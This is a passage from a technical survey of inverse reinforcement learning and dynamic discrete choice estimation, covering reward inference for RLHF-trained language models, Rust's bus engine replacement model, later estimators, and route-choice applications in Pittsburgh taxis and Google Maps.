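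Fu and colleagues also describe a problem that may help explain why Finn and colleagues' reward for pouring almonds transferred badly. As the learner improves, the reward network adapts to the learner's latest behaviour and loses what it learned about earlier, worse behaviour. The finished reward then gives poor guidance to a new learner, which starts out behaving badly. A reward can therefore fail to transfer if training stops short of the exact optimum, even when the environment and the form of the reward meet the theorem's conditions. To reduce the effect, Fu and colleagues train the classifier on samples from the previous 20 rounds.

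### Demonstrators that suit the method

In most of these tests, the researchers trained the demonstrators with the kind of algorithm that the IRL method assumes. Finn and colleagues generated their simulated demonstrations with the same policy-learning algorithm that they adapted for guided cost learning. Fu and colleagues computed policies for their small random problems by solving the soft Bellman equation, which produces exactly the softmax choices that maximum-entropy IRL assumes. Success in these tests shows that a method works when its model of the demonstrator is correct.

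A known reward also makes it possible to test what happens when the observer's model of behaviour is wrong. Suppose the true rewards are 0 for studying, 1 for the job and 2 for graduating, and simulated students choose at random one time in five and otherwise optimally, so that 90% study. An observer who assumes the softmax rule, and already knows the rewards for studying and the job, infers that studying has an advantage of log 9 = 2.2 and that graduating has a reward of 3.55. If half the students now fail, the observer forecasts that 65% will study. The true share is 10%, because the job is now slightly better and students study only when they choose at random. An experiment with softmax students cannot reveal this error, however many students it includes.

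Researchers can also use the true reward to tune their methods, which a user with only human demonstrations cannot do. Fu and colleagues chose their settings by trying many combinations, and may have compared them by the true reward.

### Language models

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from the probabilities it assigns to all possible next tokens. In IRL terms, the text so far is the state and the next token is the action. Developers often finish training with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to score answers as those people would, then adjust the language model to earn high scores. A researcher who has the scoring model can compare it with a reward inferred from the language model's text. *Insights from the Inverse* (2024) applies IRL to language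 models to reconstruct their training goals.

These demonstrators are more demanding than a simulated ant, since their behaviour comes mostly from earlier training on ordinary text. Developers usually penalise the model for moving away from its original behaviour during RLHF. If the weight on this penalty is σ and training fully succeeds, the probability of answer y to prompt x is

p(y|x) = p₀(y|x) exp( R(x,y)/σ ) / Z(x),

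where p₀ is the original model's probability, R is the score and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. This is the softmax rule with an allowance for old habits.

Suppose the original model answers a prompt politely 80% of the time and insultingly 20% of the time, and training changes this to 98% and 2%. The odds of a polite answer have risen from 4:1 to 49:1, so its score is higher than the insulting answer's by σ log(49/4) = 2.5σ. An observer without access to the original model would calculate σ log 49 = 3.9σ, and would wrongly attribute the original model's preference for politeness to the training reward.

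Even with access to both models, an observer can recover only the score differences between answers to the same prompt. Adding 10 to the score of every answer to one prompt changes the normalising constant Z(x) but not the probability of any answer. The observer therefore cannot tell whether the scoring model gave all the answers to that prompt high scores or low scores.

The text also does not show how the reward is divided among the words of an answer. A reward given at the end of the answer and one spread over its words can produce the same model. AIRL's theorem does not resolve this. Adding a word to a text has a deterministic outcome, as the theorem requires, but the theorem also requires all states to be linked through shared predecessors. Each text has only one predecessor, the same text without its last word, so only texts that differ only in their last word are linked.

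*The Alignment Auditor* (2025) measures this ambiguity by using Bayesian IRL to infer a distribution over rewards. It argues that earlier methods either returned a single overconfident estimate or did not address the ambiguity. It mainly studies a detoxified model, trained to produce less abusive text, but also covers preferences about helpfulness. The distribution narrows over successive rounds of evidence, and its width identifies unfamiliar prompts where the inferred reward should not be trusted. The analysis can also reveal shortcuts, where the reward responds to something that merely accompanies the intended quality. RLHF with the refined reward reduced toxicity by an amount comparable to RLHF with the true reward.

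That last result is good evidence that the recovered reward is useful for training, but weaker evidence that it is the original reward. Many rewards would pass the same test, including any that differ from the true one by a constant for each prompt. Further rounds of text cannot distinguish these rewards, so if the distribution narrows among them, the narrowing comes from the prior or the form of the reward model. The warnings about unfamiliar prompts do not depend on finding a unique reward. They concern where the rewards that fit the evidence disagree, which is what matters for forecasts.

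Training may also stop before the model has fully adapted to its reward. If the share of insulting answers in the example had fallen only from 20% to 8%, the inferred gap between the two answers would be 1.1σ, less than half of the 2.5σ in the scoring model. The inferred reward would then fit the model's behaviour but not the developers' reward.

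## Economic decisions estimated from records

Economists usually work from records of what people did, rather than from demonstrators whose rewards they wrote themselves. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) set the pattern for this work. Rust studied the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance at the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin, and chose each month whether to keep each bus's engine or install a rebuilt one. From these decisions, Rust inferred how Zurcher weighed the price of an engine against the cost of running an old one. He then forecast how many engines Zurcher would install at other prices.

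### Ten years of bus engines

Zurcher gave Rust the records of 162 buses from December 1974 to May 1985, with monthly odometer readings and a diary of repairs. He replaced engines after about 216,000 miles on average, but the mileage at replacement ranged from 82,400 to 387,300. Replacing an engine cost $9,499 in the newer buses and $7,513 in the 1975 models, yet Zurcher replaced the engines of the newer buses 57,600 miles earlier.

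Rust began with a simple model, solvable with a formula, in which Zurcher replaces every engine at the same mileage. The replacement mileages in the records vary too widely for this to be true. Rust therefore assumed that Zurcher also acted on information missing from the records, and represented it by the private taste shocks that lead to softmax choices. For example, a broken component makes keeping the engine less attractive that month, and a full workshop makes replacing it less attractive.

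The state in the revised model is x, the mileage since the last replacement, measured in 90 steps of 5,000 miles. The rewards are

- keeping the engine: −θx + ε(keep)
- replacing it: −RC + ε(replace).

RC is the cost of a replacement, and θ is the extra monthly running cost for each step of mileage. Running cost includes repairs, fuel, insurance and any goodwill Zurcher thought the company lost when a bus broke down. Rust had no data on these, so he inferred θ from Zurcher's choices. The cost of running a new engine does not appear because adding the same amount to both rewards would not change any decision. After a replacement, x starts again from zero. Otherwise it rises by zero, one or two steps a month, with probabilities of 39%, 60% and 1% for the 1975 buses.

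Rust estimated the model on the 104 newest buses, which supplied 8,156 monthly decisions. Only 60 of them were replacements.

Choices reveal costs only relative to the noise scale σ, and for the newer buses RC came out at 11.7σ. Rust knew from the company that a replacement cost $9,499, so σ is about $810, and θ can be converted into dollars too. Rust puts θ at $3.75 a month (his printed coefficients give $3.91), so an engine with 300,000 miles costs $225 a month more to run than a new one. For the 1975 buses, θ is only $1.70. That would solve the puzzle, because although the newer engines cost more to replace, their running costs rise more than twice as fast.

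### Did Zurcher look ahead?

Rust estimated the model with a monthly discount factor of 0.9999 and again with a discount factor of 0. With a factor of 0, Zurcher would replace an engine only when this month's extra running cost, together with the shocks, outweighed the price of a replacement. He would also count later savings if the factor were 0.9999. A new engine that saves $225 a month recovers a replacement cost of $9,499 in about 42 months.

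| | Newer buses | 1975 buses |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of replacing an engine | $9,499 | $7,513 |
| Average mileage at replacement | 199,733 | 257,336 |
| θ if Zurcher looks ahead | $3.75 | $1.70 |
| θ if he is short-sighted | $126 | $70 |
| How many times more probable the records are if he looks ahead | 11 | 6.5 |
| p-value of the test against short-sightedness | 0.029 | 0.053 |

Rust concluded that the data clearly reject the short-sighted model. But the evidence in each group is modest, and it is stronger (a p-value below 0.001) only when he pools the two groups, which his own tests show to be different. Ferrall (2021), in *Was Harold Zurcher Myopic After All?*, re-estimated the model for the 1975 buses with independent software. Ferrall's program reproduced Rust's solution of the decision problem, but ten of the 4,292 monthly readings fell into a different mileage step from Rust's, and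 the p-value rose to 0.078. A fuller version of the paper replicates all 12 of Rust's estimates and six tests, with essentially the same p-values as the original.

The test depends more heavily on the assumption that running costs rise linearly with mileage. When Rust let the cost take any value at each mileage, the two models fitted the records equally well. With a cubic cost curve, they fitted almost equally well. For every discount factor there is a cost function that produces the same choice probabilities, so the records alone cannot show whether Zurcher looked ahead.

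Rust also argued that the short-sighted model implies implausibly high running costs. If monthly costs rose by $126 for every 5,000 miles, a newer bus with 300,000 miles would cost about $7,500 a month more to run than one with a new engine, and a company would be unlikely to keep it on the road. This argument is more convincing than the p-values, but it relies on knowledge about buses that is not in the records.

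Zurcher supplied more of this knowledge. Few buses went beyond 300,000 miles without an engine replacement, so the estimated chance of replacement at high mileage depends mostly on the assumed shape of the cost function. At 450,000 miles it is about 7% a month in the forward-looking model with linear costs and over 20% in the short-sighted one. With a cubic cost function it rises steeply after 300,000 miles, and with a quadratic one it eventually falls. Rust's tests could not reject any of these shapes. He showed the curves to Zurcher, who picked the ones that level off at 7% or 8% and explained that maintenance costs rise very slowly with mileage.

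The records are evidence against the model's assumption that each month's shocks are independent of the previous month's. If that assumption held, last month's decision would not help to predict this month's once we know the mileage. It does not help for the 1975 buses, but Rust found strong evidence that it does for the newer buses (a p-value of 0.004). He suspected that lasting differences between individual buses were the cause.

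### Engines at other prices

The main use of the estimates was to forecast demand for replacement engines. Engine prices had hardly changed during the ten years, so a regression of replacements on prices could not have estimated the effect of price reliably. In the model, a price change is a change in the replacement cost RC, so one can forecast demand at any price by solving the decision problem again with the new value.

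The two versions of Zurcher react differently to a price change. Ignore the shocks for a moment, and suppose that running costs rise by g dollars every month. A forward-looking manager who replaces the engine every T months pays RC/T a month for engines and gT/2 a month, on average, for wear. The total is lowest at

T = √(2RC/g).

A short-sighted manager replaces an engine when the extra running cost equals the price of a new one, so T = RC/g. If engines become four times as expensive, the forward-looking manager waits twice as long between replacements and the short-sighted one waits four times as long.

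Rust's full calculation for the 1975 buses, with the shocks included, shows the same pattern. Both models forecast the same number of replacements at the actual price of parts, $4,343. The short-sighted model forecasts more replacements than the forward-looking one at lower prices and fewer at higher prices. All the data come from prices near $4,343, where the forecasts agree, so they cannot show which model is right about other prices.

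Every reward function that fits the data gives the same forecast for a reward change of known size, but only if the observer knows the discount factor. Rust could not estimate the discount factor precisely. Changing it from 0.9999 to 0.98 made almost no difference to the fit, because a lower discount factor and a higher replacement cost both postpone replacement. His demand curve therefore depends on the assumption that Zurcher gave the future nearly full weight, which is reasonable for a transport manager but not established by the records.

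### What a good fit can establish

Records can show that a model describes past behaviour. Rust's forward-looking model implies that Zurcher replaces the engines of the 1975 buses at 288,000 miles on average. The actual average was 257,000 miles, about half a standard deviation lower.

Researchers often go further and estimate the model on part of the data, then test its predictions on the rest. This guards against overfitting, but it does not show whether the estimated reward is the true one. The student's true, log-π and shaped rewards would all pass the test, as would a behavioural clone.

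The held-back data test the reward only if they come from different circumstances. Rust's two groups of buses allow a rough check. He estimated the replacement cost RC without using the price of an engine, and got 11.7σ for the newer buses and 10.1σ for the 1975 ones. If σ is the same in both groups, replacement should cost 16% more in the newer buses. By the company's figures, it cost 26% more. This agreement is encouraging, but the estimates are so imprecise that the true difference could easily be anywhere from 10% less to 50% more, so the check would have missed quite a large error.

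### Solving the problem for every trial reward

Rust's estimation method, the nested fixed-point algorithm, has two loops. The outer loop tries values of RC and θ. For each pair, the inner loop solves the soft Bellman equation and computes the probability of every recorded decision. The outer loop then moves to values that make the records more probable, and stops when it finds no improvement. With this method, economists could estimate models that have no formula for the solution, unlike the fixed-mileage rule that Rust had to abandon.

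The inner loop takes the most computation. With a discount factor of 0.9999, repeatedly substituting guesses for V would take about 23,000 rounds to cut the error to a tenth. Rust instead used Newton's method, which for this problem amounts to policy iteration. Each round computes the choice probabilities implied by the current guess, solves linear equations for the value of following them forever, and derives new probabilities from that value. Two rounds were enough and took about a minute on an IBM PC. A full evaluation of one trial reward against 16,000 monthly records took about four minutes.

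The choice of inner method has also distorted a comparison between estimators. Rawat and Rust describe a 2012 proposal by Su and Judd to drop the inner loop and treat the values as additional unknowns, with the Bellman equation as a constraint. Su and Judd reported that this was much faster than Rust's algorithm, but they had run it with the slow method of repeated substitution. In 2016, Iskhakov and colleagues repeated the comparison using Newton's method and found that the two approaches took about the same time, with Rust's faster on test problems with large samples.

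Newton's method is also limited, because its arithmetic grows with the cube of the number of states. With 90 mileage steps, the cube is 729,000. Adding three more variables with 90 levels each would give 66 million states and a cube of about 3 × 10²³. Most later estimators are designed to avoid part of this work.

### Reading the future from choice frequencies

Hotz and Miller's method avoids these repeated solutions, because the choice frequencies already show what the decision maker will do later. For Zurcher, the steps would be:

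1. At each mileage, count the share of months in which he replaced the engine.
2. Assume that he will follow these shares forever. For each mileage and each choice, compute the discounted number of replacements to expect, the discounted total of mileage steps, and the discounted total of the average shocks on the options he chooses.
3. Find the RC and θ that make the recorded choices most probable, when the value of a choice is −RC times the first total, −θ times the second, plus the third.

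The second step uses the softmax model's result that the average shock on a chosen action a is −σ log π(a|s). It requires solving three sets of 90 linear equations, once each. The third step is an ordinary logit regression, which runs almost instantly. The first two totals are feature expectations, as in apprenticeship learning, but calculated separately for every starting state and first action.

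This method is faster but less precise. Sixty replacements spread over 90 mileage steps give very poor estimates of the share of engines replaced at each step. Rust found that at high mileage the raw share could be 0 or 1 depending on what happened to a single bus. A share of 0 implies that replacing the engine is infinitely worse than keeping it, so the observer has to smooth the shares first, and any error in them carries over into the estimated costs.

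Aguirregabiria and Mira (2002) reduced this problem by swapping Rust's two loops. Their method starts with the observed shares, as Hotz and Miller's does, and estimates the costs. It then uses those costs to compute a better set of choice probabilities, and repeats the two steps. Each round needs one step of policy iteration, whereas Rust's algorithm solves the whole problem for every trial reward. If the rounds converge, they give the same estimate that Rust's algorithm would find from the choice probabilities.

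Estimating the choice probabilities first works because small errors in them hardly affect the values. The agent's objective is flat at the softmax probabilities because it reaches its maximum there. The student's value in state A is 2.171 when the probability of studying is 0.69. If an observer wrongly puts the probability at 0.79, the calculated value is 2.146, or 0.025 too low. If the observer puts it at 0.74, half as far off, the value is only 0.006 too low. Halving the error in the probability cuts the error in the value to about a quarter, so in large samples the noise in the first estimate no longer matters.

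### Doing without a model of transitions

These methods all need the transition probabilities. Counting is enough when the only state is mileage, but it fails when the state has many variables and hardly any combination appears twice. Adusumilli and Eckardt (2025) avoid the problem with temporal-difference learning, the family of methods to which Q-learning belongs. They write each of the totals in Hotz and Miller's second step as a weighted sum of a few chosen functions, such as x, x² and x³. Any two consecutive records then give an error,

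feature now + γ × (total at the next state and action) − (total at the present state and action),

in which the next state is the one that actually occurred. The method chooses the weights so that these errors are uncorrelated with each of the chosen functions. This takes only as many linear equations as there are functions, however many states there are. A final step corrects the cost estimates for errors in the totals.

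According to Rawat and Rust, Rust's algorithm and Aguirregabiria and Mira's use the data better than temporal-difference estimation when the transition probabilities follow a simple known formula. As the formula becomes more complicated, the two algorithms perform worse, and temporal-difference estimation eventually does better. The temporal-difference estimate also depends on the chosen functions, because a poor choice cannot represent the true totals. Adusumilli and Eckardt's second version of the method replaces these functions with a series of prediction problems. It can handle many more variables but needs more computation.

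A neural network could replace the chosen functions, but training it to minimise the squared error in the Bellman equation across the records favours understating how much the outcome matters. Suppose that 80% of those who study graduate, so the next state is worth 2 or 0. Even with the correct values, the squared error averages 0.81 × 0.8 × 0.2 × 2² = 0.52. All of this error comes from chance, since each record shows only one outcome. If the network put the value of being a graduate at 1, the chance part would fall to 0.13.

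*An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, by Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain, proposes GLADIUS, a method that uses a second network to remove this bias. The first network estimates Q(s,a), and the second estimates the average value of the next state. The difference between the actual and the average next value shows how much of the squared error is due to chance, and the method subtracts that part. Training alternates between the two networks. The first is trained to make the recorded choices probable and to satisfy the Bellman equation. Because choices alone do not fully determine the reward, the method assumes the reward of an anchor action. The estimated reward is then Q(s,a) minus γ times the second network's estimate.

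GLADIUS does not need estimated choice frequencies or transition probabilities. Kang and his coauthors prove that its error falls in proportion to 1/T and 1/N, where T is the number of training rounds and N is the number of records, if the networks can represent the true values. Rawat and Rust describe this as the first such guarantee for methods that minimise the squared error in the Bellman equation. A wrong anchor reward still does as much harm as it does in the older methods.

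Estimation within the older framework is also still getting faster. Oğuz and Bray (2026) rewrite the Bellman equation to remove the inner loop, and report speedups of up to a thousand times, even when a neural network represents the reward.

Avoiding a model of transitions helps with estimation, but some forecasts still require one. Predicting what Zurcher would do if the buses drove twice as far each month requires the new transition probabilities, which the records from the old routes do not contain.

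### Rational expectations

Zurcher's decisions depended on his beliefs about future mileage, not on the actual probabilities. Rust estimated the probabilities from odometer readings and assumed that Zurcher's beliefs matched them. Economists call this assumption rational expectations. It means that people's beliefs about what will follow from their actions match the real odds, though they need not know what will happen. For example, if 80% of students who study graduate, a student with rational expectations knows this, but not whether they will be among them.

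Methods such as GLADIUS and Adusumilli and Eckardt's also assume, less visibly, that people's beliefs about outcomes match the actual probabilities. They rely on this when they use the recorded next states in place of those beliefs.

Without assuming rational expectations, the observer must infer both the students' beliefs and their rewards from one record of choices. Suppose that all students who study in fact graduate, but they believe that only half do. If 69% study, the students' perceived advantage from studying is 0.8. With rewards of 0 for studying and 1 for the job, this means 0.9 × 0.5 × r(B) − 1 = 0.8, so graduate work must be worth 4 to them. An observer who assumes rational expectations infers 2. If the school then publishes its true graduation rate and the students believe it, the share who study rises to 93%. This observer forecasts no change, because they assumed the students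 already knew the rate.

Economists assume that people's beliefs match the true transition probabilities partly because this leaves only the rewards unknown. With enough data, an observer can estimate the probabilities and treat the beliefs as known. Economists also accept the assumption because people who make the same decision many times, with something at stake, have the chance to learn the odds. Rust makes this case for Zurcher, who had more than 20 years of experience with the buses and whose job gave him good reason to decide well. In laboratory experiments, Rust argues, subjects often have little to gain and little time to learn. The argument is much weaker for decisions that people make once or twice, such as whether to go to university.

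An observer who knows a decision-maker's reward can infer their beliefs from their choices. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study of professional tennis players by Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong. A server's reward is plausibly 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, so the direction of each serve reveals how the server thinks direction affects the chance of winning. The researchers still had to restrict the form these beliefs could take.

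### Readers, herders and car buyers

The same models are now used to describe much larger groups. In a 2026 study that Rawat and Rust review, Lee, Sudhir and Wang estimated the preferences of people who read serial fiction online, where each episode may cost money and affects whether the reader wants the next. They used adversarial IRL with the text of the chapters as part of the state. Their anchor action was stopping, which is always possible. They set its reward to zero, which is well justified because someone who has left gets nothing further from the story. Their estimates suggest charging for the most engaging episodes and leaving weaker ones free, so that readers continue to episodes they will pay for.

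In 2015, Stefano Ermon, a co-inventor of GAIL, and colleagues applied dynamic discrete choice to the migration of herders in East Africa, to simulate how they would move if water, pasture or access to land changed. Water and pasture vary with the seasons, whereas Zurcher's records had no comparable variation in engine prices. Records of the herders' movements can therefore show how they trade distance against grazing in both good and bad conditions.

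The Danish car study is closer to Zurcher's case, since the tax on new cars had barely changed. It is also harder, because car owners trade with one another. If the tax on new cars falls, fewer people want old cars, so the prices of old cars fall too and owners get less for the cars they have. Gillingham and colleagues therefore modelled the whole market and computed, for each tax rate, the prices at which every car has an owner. They used this model to forecast that most Danes would gain from a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel.

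Rawat and Rust compare such work to crash-testing a policy on a computer before trying it on people. A car maker can check its simulations by crashing a few real cars, but the Danish records contain no large tax cut to check the forecasts against. How strongly buyers respond to prices therefore has to be inferred from other price differences, such as those between new and old cars, or from assumptions about the form of the reward. A wrong assumption could change the forecast improvements in welfare, revenue and emissions without worsening the model's fit to Danish car ownership.

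## Route choices of drivers and travellers

Rust had only 60 engine replacements from which to infer the costs of running the newer buses. Researchers who study route choice have far more data, because satellite positioning (GPS) records whole journeys at little cost. Road networks suit IRL in other ways too. A state is a road segment and an action is a turn onto the next one. The map supplies the transition probabilities, because a driver who turns left ends up on the road to the left. It also lists features of every segment, such as length, speed limit and road type. The trip ends at the destination, and IRL models of route choice usually leave out discounting.

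Each destination defines a separate decision process, but researchers assume that the reward for taking a given road is the same wherever the driver is going. They can then infer one reward function from all the trips and use it to plan a route to a place that nobody in the data visited.

Shaping does little harm to route predictions. Suppose an observer wrongly adds one point to the reward for every metre climbed and subtracts one for every metre descended, which is shaping with height as the potential. Every route between the same two places has the same net climb, so the mistake doesn't change the predicted route, even after the city closes a road. It would matter only for a forecast that compares destinations, such as whether people would drive to another shopping centre. A feature that never varied in the data is a more serious problem. If no road had a toll, an observer can't tell from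 the records how many minutes a driver would give up to save a euro.

### Taxi drivers in Pittsburgh

Ziebart and colleagues tested maximum-entropy IRL on more than 100,000 miles of GPS data, collected over 12 weeks from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They matched the data to a map with over 300,000 road segments, split them into about 13,000 trips, and discarded roughly 30% of the trips as too short, too circular or too noisy. They used a fifth of the remaining trips for training and the other 7,403 for testing.

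The 22 features in their reward were the miles driven on each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. All 25 drivers shared one set of weights. Given the start and end of a test trip, each model predicted a route. The table shows the average share of the distance on which the predicted and actual routes matched, and the share of trips with at least a 90% match.

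| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route, from speed categories | 72.4% | 43.1% |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% |
| Softmax over ordinary Q, as in Bayesian IRL | 77.3% | 50.4% |
| The same weights, choosing the cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 78.8% | 53.0% |

Predicting the fastest route works well without any learning, and the best IRL model matches about six percentage points more of the distance driven. The IRL models differ less from one another, although Ziebart and colleagues report that the best model's improvement over every alternative is statistically significant. The models differ more clearly in the probability they assigned to the driver's actual route. Its average log probability was −6.85 under maximum entropy and −7.91 under the Bayesian IRL rule, so maximum entropy typically assigned it about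 2.9 times the probability.

Other accounts of this work give higher scores, which come from a second paper by the same team, *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008). The team trained on 80% of the trips instead of 20%. They also added features for the time of day, the day of the week, accidents, congestion and closures, and a separate feature for every road segment. The model matched 82.6% of the distance, and at least 90% of the distance on 61.0% of trips. Because the training data and the features changed together, the two papers do not show how much each contributed to the improvement.

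The second paper also compares inferring a reward with copying. A simple copying rule predicts each turn from what drivers did at the same junction on earlier trips to the same part of the city. When the whole map counted as one destination, this rule predicted 85.8% of 55,725 turns. With the map divided into four million cells, its accuracy fell to 59.3%, because the records contained few or no trips to most cells. The IRL model used the exact destination and predicted 91.0% of turns, or 93.2% with the added information on time and traffic. It can learn from trips to any destination because its reward describes roads, whereas the copying rule needs separate records for each destination.

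Using the same weights for everybody is still a strong simplification. Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students to choose between seven routes for a familiar journey under six conditions, such as rush hour or fresh snow. No more than eight students preferred the same route under any condition, and 15 of the 21 changed their choice with the conditions.

### Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues at Google describe a much larger application in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023). Their map has about 200 million states. They trained on 110 million trips and tested on 10 million others from the same two weeks. Rawat and Rust wrote in 2026 that they knew of no larger published application of IRL.

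The reported 16 to 24% improvement in route quality counts only exact matches, where the predicted route uses precisely the road segments that the traveller used. The baseline was a hand-tuned formula that added penalties for things like U-turns and unpaved roads to the predicted travel time. It matched 42.8% of car trips worldwide and the learned reward matched 49.6%, a gain of 6.8 percentage points, or 16%. The 24% gain was for mopeds and other two-wheelers, where the score rose from 44.8% to 55.6%. This was measured in nine metropolitan areas because Google had no worldwide data for these vehicles. For cars, the overlap between predicted and actual routes (shared segments as a fraction of all segments in either route) rose only from 69.1% to 72.1%.

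Barnes and colleagues inferred a reward instead of training a policy partly because a policy would have to make a fresh decision at each junction for every request. With a reward, Google can compute each road's reward once, store it, and find routes with ordinary search software.

Training is the difficult part, because maximum-entropy IRL works backwards from the destination one segment per round, and the average car trip covers about 100 segments. The sum over all routes may also be infinite. Suppose a driver can go round either of two blocks and return to the same junction, with a reward of −0.5 for each loop. There are 2ⁿ ways to make n loops, each with weight e^(−0.5n). Every extra loop multiplies the total weight by 2e^(−0.5) = 1.21, so the total grows without limit and the modelled driver never reaches the destination. Barnes and colleagues saw training become unstable when rewards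 came close to zero.

Their solution limits careful planning to a horizon of H segments:

1. A standard shortest-path algorithm finds the best route to the destination from every segment under the current reward.
2. Starting from the values of these routes, the program runs H rounds of the soft Bellman equation.
3. The predicted driver follows the resulting softmax probabilities for H segments, and then takes the best route.

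Only forks within the horizon count as extra options. A horizon of 0 gives maximum margin planning, 1 gives Bayesian IRL, and an unlimited horizon gives maximum entropy. A horizon of 10 produced the most accurate routes and trained 70% faster than maximum entropy. Barnes and colleagues suggest that real drivers may weigh many alternatives nearby and simplify the rest of the journey.

To fit the problem into memory, they divided the world into regions, assigned each trip to one of them and trained a separate reward for each region in parallel. They also merged each road segment that has only one exit with the next segment. Together with another form of compression, this made training 2.7 times faster with almost no effect on accuracy. Training the worldwide model still took the equivalent of 1.4 years on a single graphics processor, spread over many machines.

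The table gives the share of car trips that each method matched exactly in the nine test areas. The richer reward adds a neural network and a separate adjustable number for every road connection. These adjustable numbers make up nearly all of the 360 million parameters.

| Method | Weighted sum of features | Neural network plus a number for each connection |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 40.3% | – |
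| Hand-tuned costs | 42.7% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 42.4% | 46.8% |
| Bayesian IRL | 45.2% | 49.9% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 45.2% | 50.1% |
| Limited horizon | 45.5% | 50.3% |

The richer reward raises the score of each of the last three methods by nearly five points, while the choice among those methods changes it by less than half a point. The new method's lead over the next best has a p-value of 0.051 for cars and 0.122 for two-wheelers. Barnes and colleagues call both differences significant, which requires a looser threshold than the usual 5%. These results are weak evidence that drivers plan with a limited horizon, but a 70% gain in speed is valuable at this scale.

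The rewards learned for individual connections often correct errors in the map rather than reflect drivers' preferences. In Nottingham, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate, although the gate is never closed. Drivers used the road anyway, so the model gave it a large bonus to cancel the penalty for private roads. Correcting the map but keeping the bonus would make the model overrate the road. A newly built road would have no learned reward of its own. The regional rewards also predicted routes less well outside their own regions.

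Barnes and colleagues say that Google Maps applied the final policy on a large scale, but their scores come from recorded trips, not from users' responses to the new routes. Nobody outside Google can repeat the evaluation because privacy rules prevent the release of the data. Partly for this reason, Tran and colleagues class the result as emerging evidence.

### Making a neural reward readable

Tran and colleagues also review work on neural rewards for smaller groups of travellers. Zhao and Liang (2023) used GPS records of Shanghai taxis to infer a reward in which the value of a road depends on its context. The reward predicted routes to destinations left out of the training data. This is a fairly mild test, since a shaped reward can also pass it. Tran and colleagues note that the test does not show that the reward would hold in another city or after a change in the rules.

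A neural reward is hard for a planner to interpret because it does not reduce to a few weights. Using a travel survey from Singapore, Liang and colleagues therefore trained a simpler model to reproduce the learned policy's choices as readable decision rules. Such rules can describe the policy accurately and still misrepresent what people want. For example, if the survey does not record who has to look after children, a planner may wrongly conclude from the rules that people who stay at home for childcare prefer being there.

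Another approach is to make part of the reward readable from the start:

r = β·x + g(z),

where x contains a few features such as time and cost, β contains their weights, and g is a neural network that covers everything else. If the network can also see travel time, the two parts may compete to explain it. A weight of −1 on time with g = 0 fits exactly as well as a weight of −0.5 with g = −0.5 × time. A planner who reads only β would then put the value of an hour saved at half its true level. Tran and colleagues list several remedies, such as penalising any overlap between the two parts or estimating them in stages.

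### Advice, missing information and hidden constraints

Google's training data came from people who were using its navigation, so a recorded route may reflect the app's advice rather than the driver's preference. Suppose 60% of drivers follow the app and the other 40% are indifferent between two routes and split evenly. If the app recommends route A, 80% of drivers take it. Fitting the softmax rule to these choices gives A an advantage of log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, although no driver prefers it. If the app switches to route B, the fitted model still predicts 80% for A, but the true share is 20%. Testing on held-out trips from before the switch would not reveal the error.

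Drivers and researchers may also know different things. The predicted travel times in Barnes and colleagues' model come from historical traffic, while a driver may see a queue ahead and leave the main road. In the model, that detour can only be a preference for the side street or noise. Drivers may also know less than researchers. A visitor who doesn't know a shortcut looks like someone who dislikes it, and a new signpost would change that visitor's route without changing any preference.

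Tran and colleagues give the example of a parent who must reach a school before a deadline and then go to work. If the parent avoids a toll road, the reason could be the price, the school run, lack of access to a vehicle, poor information, congestion or a gap in the GPS record.

These reasons lead to different forecasts. Suppose that 40 of 100 drivers must pass a school that the toll road bypasses, and that half of the other 60 take the toll road. The observer sees 30% on the toll road and infers that it has a disadvantage of 0.85. If the city abolishes the toll, a change worth 1 to every driver, the observer forecasts that 54% will use the road. The true figure is 44%, because the 40 drivers who must pass the school still cannot use it and 73% of the others now do.

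Tran and colleagues recommend treating known restrictions as limits on what a traveller can do. A large penalty does not fully rule out a forbidden turn. With a penalty of 5, the softmax rule still sends about one driver in 150 through it when the alternative is otherwise equal, and more if the alternative gets worse. Limits that build up over a day, such as a travel budget or the charge in a battery, should be part of the state. Hidden personal constraints are harder to identify, because an unused road may be unattractive, unavailable or unknown to the driver. Route records alone rarely show which, so researchers need surveys or repeated observations of the same person under different conditions.

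Forecasts for a whole city must also account for congestion. If a toll moves thousands of drivers to another road, that road becomes slower and some of them move back. The forecaster has to recompute travel times and choices until the two are consistent, much as Gillingham and colleagues recomputed car prices for each Danish tax rate. Tran and colleagues found little evidence on how well learned rewards predict responses to real tolls, closures or new services. They propose estimating a model on data from before such a change and comparing its forecasts with what travellers do afterwards, without refitting it.

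## Field experiments that check the inferred preferences

The before-and-after test that Tran and colleagues propose is most informative when the change reaches only some people and chance decides which ones. The researchers then proceed in four steps:

1. Divide people at random into two groups and change the conditions for one of them.
2. Infer a reward function from the untreated group, and from the treated group's records before the change.
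3. Put the change into the model, solve the decision problem again and forecast what the treated group will do.
4. Compare the forecast with what that group did.

Random assignment removes the risk that people in the second environment have different tastes, as students who choose a school with a high failure rate might. If a lottery decides who faces the new conditions, then apart from chance differences, both groups have the same mix of rewards, and the difference in their behaviour is the effect of the change.

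How much a correct forecast reveals about the reward depends on what the experiment changes. Suppose a lottery gives some students a payment worth 0.5 for studying. The advantage of studying rises from 0.8 to 1.3, and 79% of them study. The true, log-π and shaped rewards all forecast 79%, while a behavioural clone forecasts 69%. The experiment would show that the clone is wrong but could not identify the true reward. If the lottery instead sent students to a school where half fail, the three rewards would give different forecasts, and the result would rule out two of them. The main field tests so far have changed what people are paid.

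### Mexico's payments for school attendance

In 1997 the Mexican government began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor rural families if their children attended at least 85% of school days. The payments were highest in grades 7 to 9, when many children drop out, and slightly higher for girls. Together with some other cash aid, they averaged 55 US dollars a month, about a quarter of family income. To evaluate the programme, its designers randomly divided 506 villages into 320 where families received payments from autumn 1998 and 186 where they did not.

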